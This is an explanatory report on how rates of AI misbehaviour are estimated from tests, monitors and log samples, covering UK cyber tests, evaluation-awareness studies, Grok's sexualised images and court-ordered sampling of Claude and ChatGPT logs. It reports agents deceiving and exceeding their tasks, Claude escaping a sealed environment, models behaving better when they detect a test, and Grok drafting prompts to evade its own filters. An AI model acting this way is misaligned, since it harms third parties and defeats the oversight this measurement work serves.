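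Ten in 122 is 8.2%, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one, out of 35 runs, and the other five models for none, out of a combined 44. AISI would have had a different overall rate with a different mix of models.

The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The usual 95% confidence interval for 10 in 122 is about 4% to 15%, but it is probably too narrow even for a repeat of the same test, because the calculation assumes independent runs.

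This test differs from ordinary use, where the public gets these models with the filters on and most people don't ask an agent to solve a hacking challenge. In some of the runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour. The behaviour also occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, but we can't work out how much lower from the 122 runs. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The ten runs do establish a breach claim, since they show that agents can do this without anyone telling them to deceive.

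Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That is nearly 4,000 times lower than the rate in the British runs, but the two rates measure different things. In Anthropic's three incidents, Claude got out of a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Most of the 141,006 runs may have had no route to the internet, and such runs would add to the denominator without giving the model any opportunity to do harm. A better comparison would count only the runs in which the model had that opportunity.

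### When a model recognises a test

Even a test that copied every condition of ordinary use might give the wrong rate if the model could tell it was a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them.

The best-known evidence that this affects behaviour comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In 2025 they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common and unawareness made them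 more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests, so 0.4% can't be taken as the rate users would see.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result that Anthropic obtained with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers used steering, which alters a model's internal activity, to suppress the model's remarks about being tested. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

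Other studies have found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without acting on it. It cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap of more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model goes along with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it thinks it is not. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour when models stated it.

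That last finding leaves open what happens when models don't mention being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six openly available models for a difference between tests and real use. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the average difference in the model's internal activity to score other prompts. At the best layer of each model, the score separated real users' prompts from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, in the right order, and 0.5 is guesswork. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal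 score hardly predicted which answers did.

This is weaker evidence of hidden awareness than it may appear, because benchmark questions differ from real users' prompts in topic and style as well as purpose. But it is still a reason not to treat a model's silence as proof that it mistook a test for real use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* therefore treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness, and adds that developers often show outsiders only part of a model's reasoning.

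It is also difficult to measure directly a model's awareness that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that the choice of model used to generate the examples of ordinary use could change which models ranked as most aware, and that a question that drew out awareness well in one model could do little better than chance in another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a marker when it recognises a test, which gives researchers known cases to check their methods against. Nobody yet has a correction factor for converting a rate measured in tests into a rate in deployment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model had voiced awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

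Models do not always behave better when they think they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, in one of Anthropic's three incidents Mythos 5 correctly worked out that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack. It then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation, and never revisited that conclusion. In a hacking exercise, the model is supposed to attack the target, so a mistaken belief that the target is simulated can lead to real harm.

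Logs of ordinary use largely avoid this problem, which is one reason to use production traffic to predict failure rates. If the pharmacy draws its sample after the month has ended, the assistant couldn't have known which conversations someone would read, so the draw can't have influenced what it wrote. It might still behave differently if it could tell which customers or channels the company logs. The coverage gap would then contain the conversations in which it was least careful.

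## What if the monitor that reads the logs makes mistakes?

Even with a complete log and a perfectly random sample, the pharmacy team's monitor can misread a conversation. It may mistake the size of a packet for a dose, or overlook a dose that the assistant wrote out in words. Two numbers measure the monitor's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true breaches that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it passes.

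### Why most flags are false when breaches are rare

Suppose the assistant stated a dose in 0.01% of September's 10 million conversations, and a language model with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity reads all of them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose stated | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No dose stated | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

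Only about 8% of the flags mark real breaches. The monitor misjudges one harmless conversation in 1,000, but there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every breach, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. If the assistant had stated a dose in 5% of conversations, about 98% of the same monitor's flags would have been correct. If a vendor quotes only the monitor's error rates, the pharmacy can't tell how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on how common breaches are.

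The raw flag rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate. People could read all 10,899 flagged conversations and throw out the false alarms, which would leave 900 confirmed breaches as a reliable minimum for the month. They would still miss the other 100, which are scattered among the nearly 10 million conversations the monitor passed, about one in every 100,000.

### Correcting the flag rate

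If the team knows the monitor's error rates, it can work backwards from the flags. Writing θ for the true breach rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the expected flag rate p is:

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

The first term is the true alarms and the second the false ones. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

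For September, that is (0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0001, which is the true rate of 0.01%.

This works only because the example supplies the exact specificity. An error of 0.01 percentage point in that figure is enough to make 1,000 breaches indistinguishable from none. Suppose the team believes the specificity is 99.91% when it is really 99.9%. Its estimate for September more than doubles, to 0.021%, and in a month with no breaches it would report 0.011%, or about 1,100 conversations with breaches. If the team instead understates specificity by the same amount, September's estimate falls below zero.

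Nobody knows a monitor's specificity that precisely without a great deal of hand-reading. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for language models that grade other models' answers, with error rates estimated from a calibration set, a collection of examples that both people and the model have judged. They also show how the uncertainty in those rates enters the confidence interval. Before some small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is:

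[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of conversations that the monitor judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and breaching conversations in the calibration set. An ordinary interval for the flag rate includes only the term with n, which is almost zero when the monitor reads 10 million conversations. The other two terms depend on how many conversations people have read for the calibration set.

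With 3,000 harmless and 100 breaching conversations in the calibration set, the pharmacy's margin of error is about 0.13 percentage points, for a rate of 0.01%. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the monitor's specificity. To reduce the margin to 0.01 points, people would have to label about 475,000 harmless conversations. The team would do better to ignore the monitor and count the doses in a random 3,000 conversations by hand. The ordinary formula then gives a margin of about 0.04 points, though it is crude at such low counts.

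The correction is far more useful when breaches are common. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. When 30% of answers are marked correct, about 200 calibration examples are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

### Using people to correct the machine's total

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the hand-read conversations. Suppose breaches are more frequent, at around 1%. The monitor labels all 10 million conversations and flags 1.2% of them. People then read a random 3,000 without seeing the monitor's labels and find 30 breaches. The monitor had flagged 33 of those 3,000 conversations. Of these flags, 27 were correct and six were false alarms, and the monitor missed three breaches.

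The monitor therefore overcounted by three in 3,000, or 0.1 percentage points. Subtracting this from its figure for the whole month gives an estimate of 1.1%.

The margin of error now depends mainly on how often the people and the monitor disagreed, which was nine times. The margin is 0.20 points, and it would have been 0.36 if the team had used only the 30 breaches that people found. Without the monitor, people would have had to read about 9,900 conversations to get a margin of 0.20 points.

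*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that such intervals are valid without any assumption about the model that supplies the labels. A poor monitor makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate, because the random hand-read sample measures the monitor's errors on the same traffic. The guarantee no longer holds if the team chooses the 3,000 conversations itself instead of drawing them at random.

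Simply subtracting the monitor's error can do more harm than good when the monitor is bad enough. *PPI++*, a later version of the method, therefore gives the monitor's labels an adjustable weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) sets out the estimate, which in the pharmacy's terms is:

λ × (flag rate on the rest of the traffic) + average of (human label − λ × monitor's label) in the hand-read part

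Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the human count. The estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, and with a well-chosen λ it varies no more than the human count alone.

For rare breaches, though, this protects against loss but does little else. At a breach rate of 0.01%, with the monitor from the first table, the best λ is about 0.08 and the monitor narrows the margin by only 4%. Its flags are so often false that they hardly help predict what people would find.

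### When the judge is a language model

Researchers call using a language model as a monitor "LLM-as-a-judge". Most of their experiments use answers to test questions rather than production logs, but the same arithmetic applies. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), people commonly report the judge's raw score as if it were the true value, without a correction or an uncertainty interval.

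Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and one that guesses has a J of 0. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so at a J of 0.1 any mismatch in the calibration grows tenfold. A low J is therefore a good reason to distrust a corrected estimate. When breaches are rare, the correction can fail even at a high J, as it does for the pharmacy's monitor, which has a J of 0.899.

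A judge's accuracy measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler tested this on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, its J was 0.38 for Qwen's and only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. In biology, using one model's calibration to correct the other's score could even reverse the comparison, so that the corrected estimate ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. A pharmacy could make the same mistake if it calibrated its monitor on its old assistant and reused that calibration to check whether the new one was safer.

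Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen to prediction-powered inference because, as they show, it stays unbiased when the calibration examples have a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test examples, while the alternatives may not. But this requires the judge's error rates to depend only on whether an answer is right, and in real traffic they probably depend on many other things.

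Suppose all the monitor's false alarms come from conversations about medicines. If those conversations rise from 1% of traffic to 4% in flu season, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. The true breach rate might also rise fourfold, to 0.04%, but a correction that uses September's specificity would give an estimate of about 0.37%.

In Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison became worse than the raw one once J differed by 0.3 between the two models. PPI++, calibrated separately for each model, stayed reliable. PPI++ seems the better choice for a company that samples its own logs, because the company can draw the hand-read conversations at random from the same month and the same version of the assistant. It then doesn't have to assume that error rates measured elsewhere apply to its own logs.

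All these methods treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. If two pharmacists disagree about whether repeating a leaflet counts as stating a dose, the correction moves the monitor towards whichever interpretation the company adopted.

### Grok's three million images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) extrapolates from a random sample that a machine read. Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, the social network X, which belongs to the same group, let users edit any posted image with Grok in one click. Grok's account posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them without access to xAI's logs.

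Researchers at the centre, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew 20,000 images at random from those Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. Grok's account had 4,621,335 posts containing images in that period, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued*. An AI tool classified which images were photorealistic and sexualised. For images of children, the researchers used an AI-assisted process and then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18.

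| | In the sample | Share | Extrapolated total | 95% sampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

The intervals in the last column come from the ordinary formula for a proportion, which accounts only for random variation in which logs were sampled.

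For the larger figure, the tool's mistakes matter much more than sampling error. The centre reports an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that were correctly flagged, so it doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common. The true total would be about 2.7 million if every mistake was a false alarm and about 3.3 million if every mistake was a miss. That range is ten times as wide as the sampling interval, and it assumes that the tool was as accurate on these images as on the ones used to score it.

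Hand-labelling a random 1,000 of the 20,000 images would have been an easy way to correct for the tool's mistakes. If those mistakes split evenly between false alarms and misses, prediction-powered inference would then give the estimated total a margin of error of about 80,000 images either way. Even without the hand labels, the finding that more than half of the images met the definition seems sound.

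Errors could distort the figure for children more easily because such images were rare. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of the other images would have raised about 200 false alarms, twice the number of images reported, so the manual check was essential. But reviewers who check only the flagged images cannot find the ones the tool missed. If the process caught 80% of the relevant images, the corrected total would be about 29,000, which is above the top of the interval. Reviewers can also misjudge age, which could make the figure too high or too low.

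A spokesperson for the centre later told the South West Londoner that the figures came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). The random draw supports "representative", but "manually reviewed" overstates the checking, since the centre's report describes manual review only for the images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advised some caution for this reason.

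The definition also limits the finding, because it covered people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses. The researchers did not analyse the users' prompts or the original pictures, so they could not estimate how many images Grok made without the subject's consent or how many originals were already sexualised. The sampling frame covered only Grok's public posts on X, so it left out images that people made privately in the Grok app or on its website.

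Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a separate count for the *New York Times* in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, supplied the total of 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December. The reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and a second to classify whether the images were sexual, and people checked a selection. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million images, were sexualized images of women.

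Conger and colleagues' minimum is far below three million, but they counted only images of women and aimed for a conservative figure. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the centre's total included almost two million images of women, which is close to that minimum. The agreement is useful because the two teams used different tools. Conger and colleagues' much larger sample of 525,000 images adds less than its size suggests, because sampling error was already tiny with the centre's 20,000 and they do not report whether they chose their images at random.

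An earlier count shows how much a figure for children depends on the period covered and on who or what judges the images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the surge. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of them, or about 400, as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics researchers reviewed that subset by hand and identified 30 images of young people in minimal clothing, or about 0.15% of the total. The 2% measures only apparent age, so it isn't comparable to the centre's 0.5%. The 0.15% is more comparable, though the dates and definitions still differ.

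xAI answered a request for comment with an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). X made no immediate comment to AFP, and neither company replied to the *New York Times*. Musk had said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, which does not contradict the estimate, because the centre's definition did not require nudity. The email offered no rival count, although xAI was far better placed than any outsider to produce one.

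Virginia and Oregon cited the centre's estimates when they sued four of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. X's safety team blamed users who deliberately broke its terms of service, and said it was blocking such prompts and working with law enforcement. Virginia's complaint also relies on evidence that needs no extrapolation. Its investigators used a test account, and they say Grok explained which words had triggered its filters, drafted a prompt to avoid them and then carried it out.

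## What have courts decided about samples of chatbot logs?

Anyone could sample Grok's images because they appeared publicly on X. Conversations with Claude and ChatGPT are private, so an opponent in a lawsuit can read them only if the company agrees or a judge orders it. Judges have ordered it in two US copyright cases, one against Anthropic in California and one against OpenAI in New York. Most of the rulings concern the sample's size, how to draw it and who may read it. The New York court has yet to decide what its sample proves about ChatGPT.

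### How many of Claude's conversations?

Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023. They allege that Anthropic trained Claude on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduces them for users. During discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, the publishers asked for records of lyrics in Claude's conversations. The relevant logs run from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024. The parties agreed that Claude's typical uses could be relevant, but searching all the logs was impractical. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample (*Order Resolving Discovery Disputes*, 2025).

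Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, put the total at hundreds of millions of records; the exact number is under seal. Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, noted that "statistical significance" normally describes the result of a test, not a sample, and took the judge to mean a representative sample. She calculated the size it needed with this formula:

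n = Z²(1 − p) / (pE²)

Here n is the number of records, p is the expected rate of lyric requests, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. E is the relative error, which is the margin of error divided by p. If p is 0.006% and E is 25%, the margin of error is 0.0015 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.0045% to 0.0075%. The formula comes from setting the ordinary margin of error for a proportion, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), equal to E × p and solving for n.

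When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1 and the formula reduces to np ≈ Z²/E². Here np is the expected number of lyric requests in the sample, so the relative error depends almost entirely on that number. A relative error of 25% requires about 61 requests and one of 5% requires about 1,540, whether they are found among a million records or a billion.

Both sides used a rate of 0.006%, or 60 requests per million records. They disagreed about E.

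| | Relative error | Records | Lyric requests expected | 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 25% | 1 million | 60 | 45 to 75 |
| Court's order | 11.3% | 5 million | 300 | 53 to 67 |
| Publishers' proposal | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 | 57 to 63 |

The formula alone gives 25.6 million records for an error of 5%. The publishers' slightly lower figure may include a finite-population correction, which would explain the difference if the logs held 500 to 600 million records.

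The rate of 0.006% was only a planning assumption. The publishers accepted it for the sake of argument, and the judge adopted it as an agreed parameter without finding that it was true. If the real rate is ten times higher, a sample of 5 million contains about 3,000 lyric requests, with a relative error under 4%.

Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) sets out both sides' arguments. The publishers objected to a single assumed rate because some of the uses they cared about might be much rarer than ordinary lyric requests. They cited an allegation that Anthropic's founder had used Claude to search for their lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had claimed millions of records contained the word "lyric", but were now treating lyric requests as if they were as rare as lightning strikes.

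Anthropic's reply is sound for the overall rate, since a common event needs a smaller sample. The publishers were right that a sample large enough for the overall rate may be too small for a rare kind of use. But their own proposal, a sample of 24.5 million from 500 million records, wouldn't have solved the problem in their example, because it has only about a 5% chance of including any particular conversation. Searching the founder's account would be a better way to find the founder's prompts.

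In May 2025, Judge van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the sample size at 5 million pairs, each a prompt and Claude's answer (*Order on Joint Discovery Submissions*, 2025). At the hearing, the publishers' expert had accepted relative errors from 5% to 25%, and Chen had accepted 10% to 50%. The judge chose about 11.3%, which was within both ranges, to balance the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case. The odd percentage suggests that she chose 5 million first and calculated the error from it, although the order presents the sample size as calculated from the error.

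### The declaration with an invented citation

One of the articles that Chen's declaration cited in support of a 25% error didn't exist under the title and authors she gave. Anthropic's lawyers explained that they had used Claude to format citations, and that Claude had made up the title and authors. The link led to a real article, which a person had found through a Google search, so the judge thought the matter serious but less grave than it had first appeared. The judge found it hard to understand how a manual check had missed the false title and authors.

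The judge struck paragraph 9, which contained the citation and the claim that statisticians widely accept a 25% error for very rare events. She said the citation error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration and was a factor in her conclusion. She left in place the paragraphs containing the formula and the calculation for a rate of 0.006%, and anyone can check that arithmetic. The loss of credibility probably mattered more to the question of whether 25% is precise enough, which is a matter of judgement.

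### Random draws or fixed periods?

The publishers had proposed taking the records from a fixed set of days before and after they sued. Chen objected that weekdays differ from weekends, that Claude's user base was growing quickly, and that product updates or marketing campaigns might have changed what people asked. Records from the days around the lawsuit might also include tests by the publishers' own agents. Anthropic wanted a random sample from the whole six months.

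The judge ordered a random sample of 5 million pairs, half from 22 September to 18 October 2023, the day of the suit, and half from the following months up to 22 March 2024. This stratified sample lets the parties see whether use of Claude changed after the suit.

The first period lasts 27 days and the second lasts 156, so half of the sample comes from 15% of the days. If the rate of lyric requests changed between the periods, the raw percentage in the 5 million pairs is a poor estimate for the six months. Analysts therefore need to weight each period by its share of the traffic. If traffic and the rate were even throughout, the relative error of the weighted estimate would be about 14%, not 11.3%, because the longer period has a smaller share of the records than of the traffic. The relative error for each period on its own would be about 16%.

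Chen's worry about test prompts matters because a rate of 0.006% in 500 million records means only 30,000 lyric requests. The publishers had handed over about 4,659 prompts and answers from their own investigation, and a few thousand tests would noticeably raise the rate if they fell within the six months. The March order makes it possible to account for these tests because it required Anthropic to identify accounts belonging to its own staff and, where it knew of them, to the publishers. Anthropic could replace other users' names with anonymous labels, as long as the labels stayed linked to the prompts. Analysts can also use those labels to check whether a few heavy users account for most of the lyric requests.

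### Anthropic may not disown the sample

In March, before anyone had settled the sample size, Judge van Keulen barred Anthropic from later claiming that the sample was not "a statistically significant representation" of the six months of data. Otherwise, Anthropic could have argued for a small sample, seen an unfavorable result and then objected that the sample was too small.

By its terms, this rule limits only what Anthropic may argue. It is not a finding that the sample is accurate. It also covers only the six months, so it doesn't support applying the results to later versions of Claude.

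Another part of the May order concerned the difference between proving a breach and estimating a rate. Anthropic asked for all the prompts the publishers had tried, including those that failed to produce lyrics. It argued that a few successes would be weak evidence of how easily Claude infringes if they had taken hundreds of failed attempts. The judge refused, partly because lawyers' unsuccessful prompts count as protected work product. She also noted that the publishers had so far cited their results only as examples of infringement, and that it was unclear how they would prove "massive use". She left Anthropic free to ask again for specific facts, which it may need to do if the publishers use those examples to argue that infringement is common.

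### Do people delete different conversations?

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The publishers of the *New York Daily News* and other newspapers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the media company Ziff Davis have brought similar cases. Among other things, they complain that ChatGPT repeats passages from their articles, which the parties call regurgitation.

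In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang raised the possibility that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete those conversations. The remaining logs would then contain too few such conversations. The size of the error would depend, by Meng's identity, on how strongly deletion was associated with this use. On 13 May Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, and on 29 May she ordered the parties to begin sampling them.

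*[Proposed] Order re* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), a protocol OpenAI drafted in June, called for two random samples of 5 million records each, a size taken from the order against Anthropic. The first would come from all US consumer use of the relevant models between 14 April and 14 May 2025. The second would leave out temporary chats and anything users had deleted. OpenAI would search the prompts in both samples for the plaintiffs' names and web domains and for the word "paywall", and compare the number of hits. If the numbers did not differ materially, the order to preserve logs would end.

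The design is weaker than it looks, because most conversations in the first sample are the same kind as those in the second. Suppose that users deleted 10% of conversations, and that the search terms appear in 60 per million of the kept ones and 120 per million of the deleted ones. The expected counts are then 330 in the first sample and 300 in the second. Even if deleted and kept conversations were alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Comparing 5 million deleted conversations with 5 million kept ones would give about 600 hits against 300, a gap too large to attribute to chance. More common search terms would make a difference easier to detect with either design.

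The available copy of the draft is undated and unsigned, and it is unclear whether Judge Wang signed it. The News Plaintiffs (2026), in a memorandum asking the court to penalise OpenAI, say the comparison did take place under her order of 29 May. Redactions in the public version hide the result, so outsiders can't tell whether deleted conversations differed from the rest.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

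The parties negotiated the main sample separately. According to a November court filing by OpenAI (2025), the plaintiffs proposed a method in May 2025 that would have required more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The plaintiffs asked the court to order 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but eventually accepted 20 million. They now describe this as a first step and say they reserved the right to ask for more.

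Both sides' filings indicate that the plaintiffs chose the conversations. In August 2025 they sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million, picked from metadata OpenAI had supplied. The plaintiffs say OpenAI later replaced some of them. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports only that a judge ordered OpenAI to produce the conversations, which could suggest that OpenAI chose them. The public versions of the two filings don't show whether the plaintiffs drew their list at random, but OpenAI said in November 2025 that the sample was meant to support statistically significant conclusions about all past conversations.

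OpenAI then wanted to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those related to the plaintiffs' articles. It argued that more than 99.99% were irrelevant and that producing them would invade millions of users' privacy. The plaintiffs had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 conversations.

On 10 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs with identifying details removed. She faulted OpenAI for failing to explain why the order against Anthropic was not a useful guide. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so the California judge did not have to weigh privacy against compulsory production. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Judge Wang's order on 5 January 2026. He held that users had a weaker privacy interest in conversations they had voluntarily shared with OpenAI than the interest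 at stake in a wiretapping case OpenAI relied on. He also held that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring the least burdensome form of discovery.

OpenAI's privacy concern was real, since removing names doesn't always prevent identification. But including irrelevant conversations in the sample was useful, because if OpenAI had handed over only its own search results, the plaintiffs could not have checked what the search had missed.

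The plaintiffs later obtained two more datasets, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023 for Project Giraffe, an internal project on regurgitation. The plaintiffs say that the court ordered OpenAI to produce the larger dataset after a long fight, and that OpenAI then replied that they had been able to inspect it since April 2025. OpenAI had called both datasets unrepresentative and incomplete. According to the plaintiffs, neither includes conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages to answer a question.

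### Twenty-four matches in 20 million

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. It argues that training on the articles was fair use, in part because ChatGPT almost never reproduces them. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched the 20 million conversations for the plaintiffs' articles and found 24 instances of ChatGPT reproducing their text word for word.

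The 24 matches amount to a rate of 1.2 per million. If the sample was random and the search accurate, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The relative error is about 40%. This is much larger than in the order against Anthropic, even though the sample is four times the size, because there are so few matches.

To turn the rate into a total, we need the number of conversations in the population, which the public filings don't give. OpenAI referred in 2025 to "hundreds of millions" of conversations each month and "billions" in storage. The plaintiffs say OpenAI has compressed "tens of billions" of logs since the *Times* sued. The two descriptions may cover different dates, and a log may not be the same as a conversation.

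| Conversations in the population | Estimated instances | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,200 | 770 to 1,790 |
| 5 billion | 6,000 | 3,800 to 8,900 |
| 30 billion | 36,000 | 23,000 to 54,000 |

OpenAI can truthfully call regurgitation extremely rare even though, as the plaintiffs could point out, the same count implies thousands of instances. OpenAI's fair use argument depends more on the rate than on the total, because OpenAI contends that rare and isolated copying cannot replace the articles in the market. OpenAI acknowledges in its memorandum that whether any one instance infringes copyright is a separate question.

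The count also depends on what the search could detect. A search for verbatim text misses close paraphrases. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI mentions are 29 and 43 words. When OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January, but the plaintiffs say many remain, including in their names and web domains. A redaction within a copied passage could prevent a match, so the true count in the sample may be higher than 24.

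OpenAI says that the plaintiffs' own experts reached similarly low rates.

| Whose analysis | Rate reported by OpenAI | Equivalent in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The *Times* and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The last two rates can't come from 20 million conversations, because a count of instances can't be a fraction such as 0.4. Across all three datasets, which total 108 million conversations, they would correspond to about nine and two instances. The publishers also own very different numbers of articles, so a low rate for The Intercept may only mean that it has less text to copy. The five figures therefore aren't directly comparable, but they broadly support OpenAI's claim that verbatim matches are rare in the conversations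 searched.

OpenAI's memorandum also mentions 68 alleged regurgitations across the 108 million conversations. If they include all 24 that its expert found, the other 88 million conversations contain at most 44, or 0.5 per million, compared with 1.2 per million in the expert's 20 million. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. It might be explained by the lack of web searches in the other datasets, their dates, or differences in how the experts searched. Whatever the reason, pooling all 108 million conversations would not give a better estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

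Both sides also ran tests that tried to make the models repeat articles. The plaintiffs' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some with settings or models that ordinary ChatGPT users can't get. OpenAI says they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles at issue. These tests help show what the models can reproduce, but they can't replace the logs as evidence of what users received.

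### The motion to exclude the sample

On 9 July 2026, two months before it filed its memorandum, OpenAI faced a request from the plaintiffs that the court bar it from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported the plaintiffs' two main accusations, that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and that for two years it hid tools that could search for their articles.

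The first accusation is about which logs were available to sample. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations after the *Times* sued, including temporary chats and ones that users had deleted, and that it kept deleting conversations after Judge Wang's order of 13 May 2025. They also allege that it destroyed nearly all its API logs. OpenAI has told them that it doesn't control its enterprise customers' logs. The sample therefore covers at most the consumer conversations that OpenAI kept, and the public can't tell how much is missing.

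The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI altered the sample. By their account, it replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations, or 5%, because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They call the second group 5% as well, but it is 3.7% of 20 million. They say the changes left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT used web pages, which are the conversations most likely to contain any copying from recent articles.

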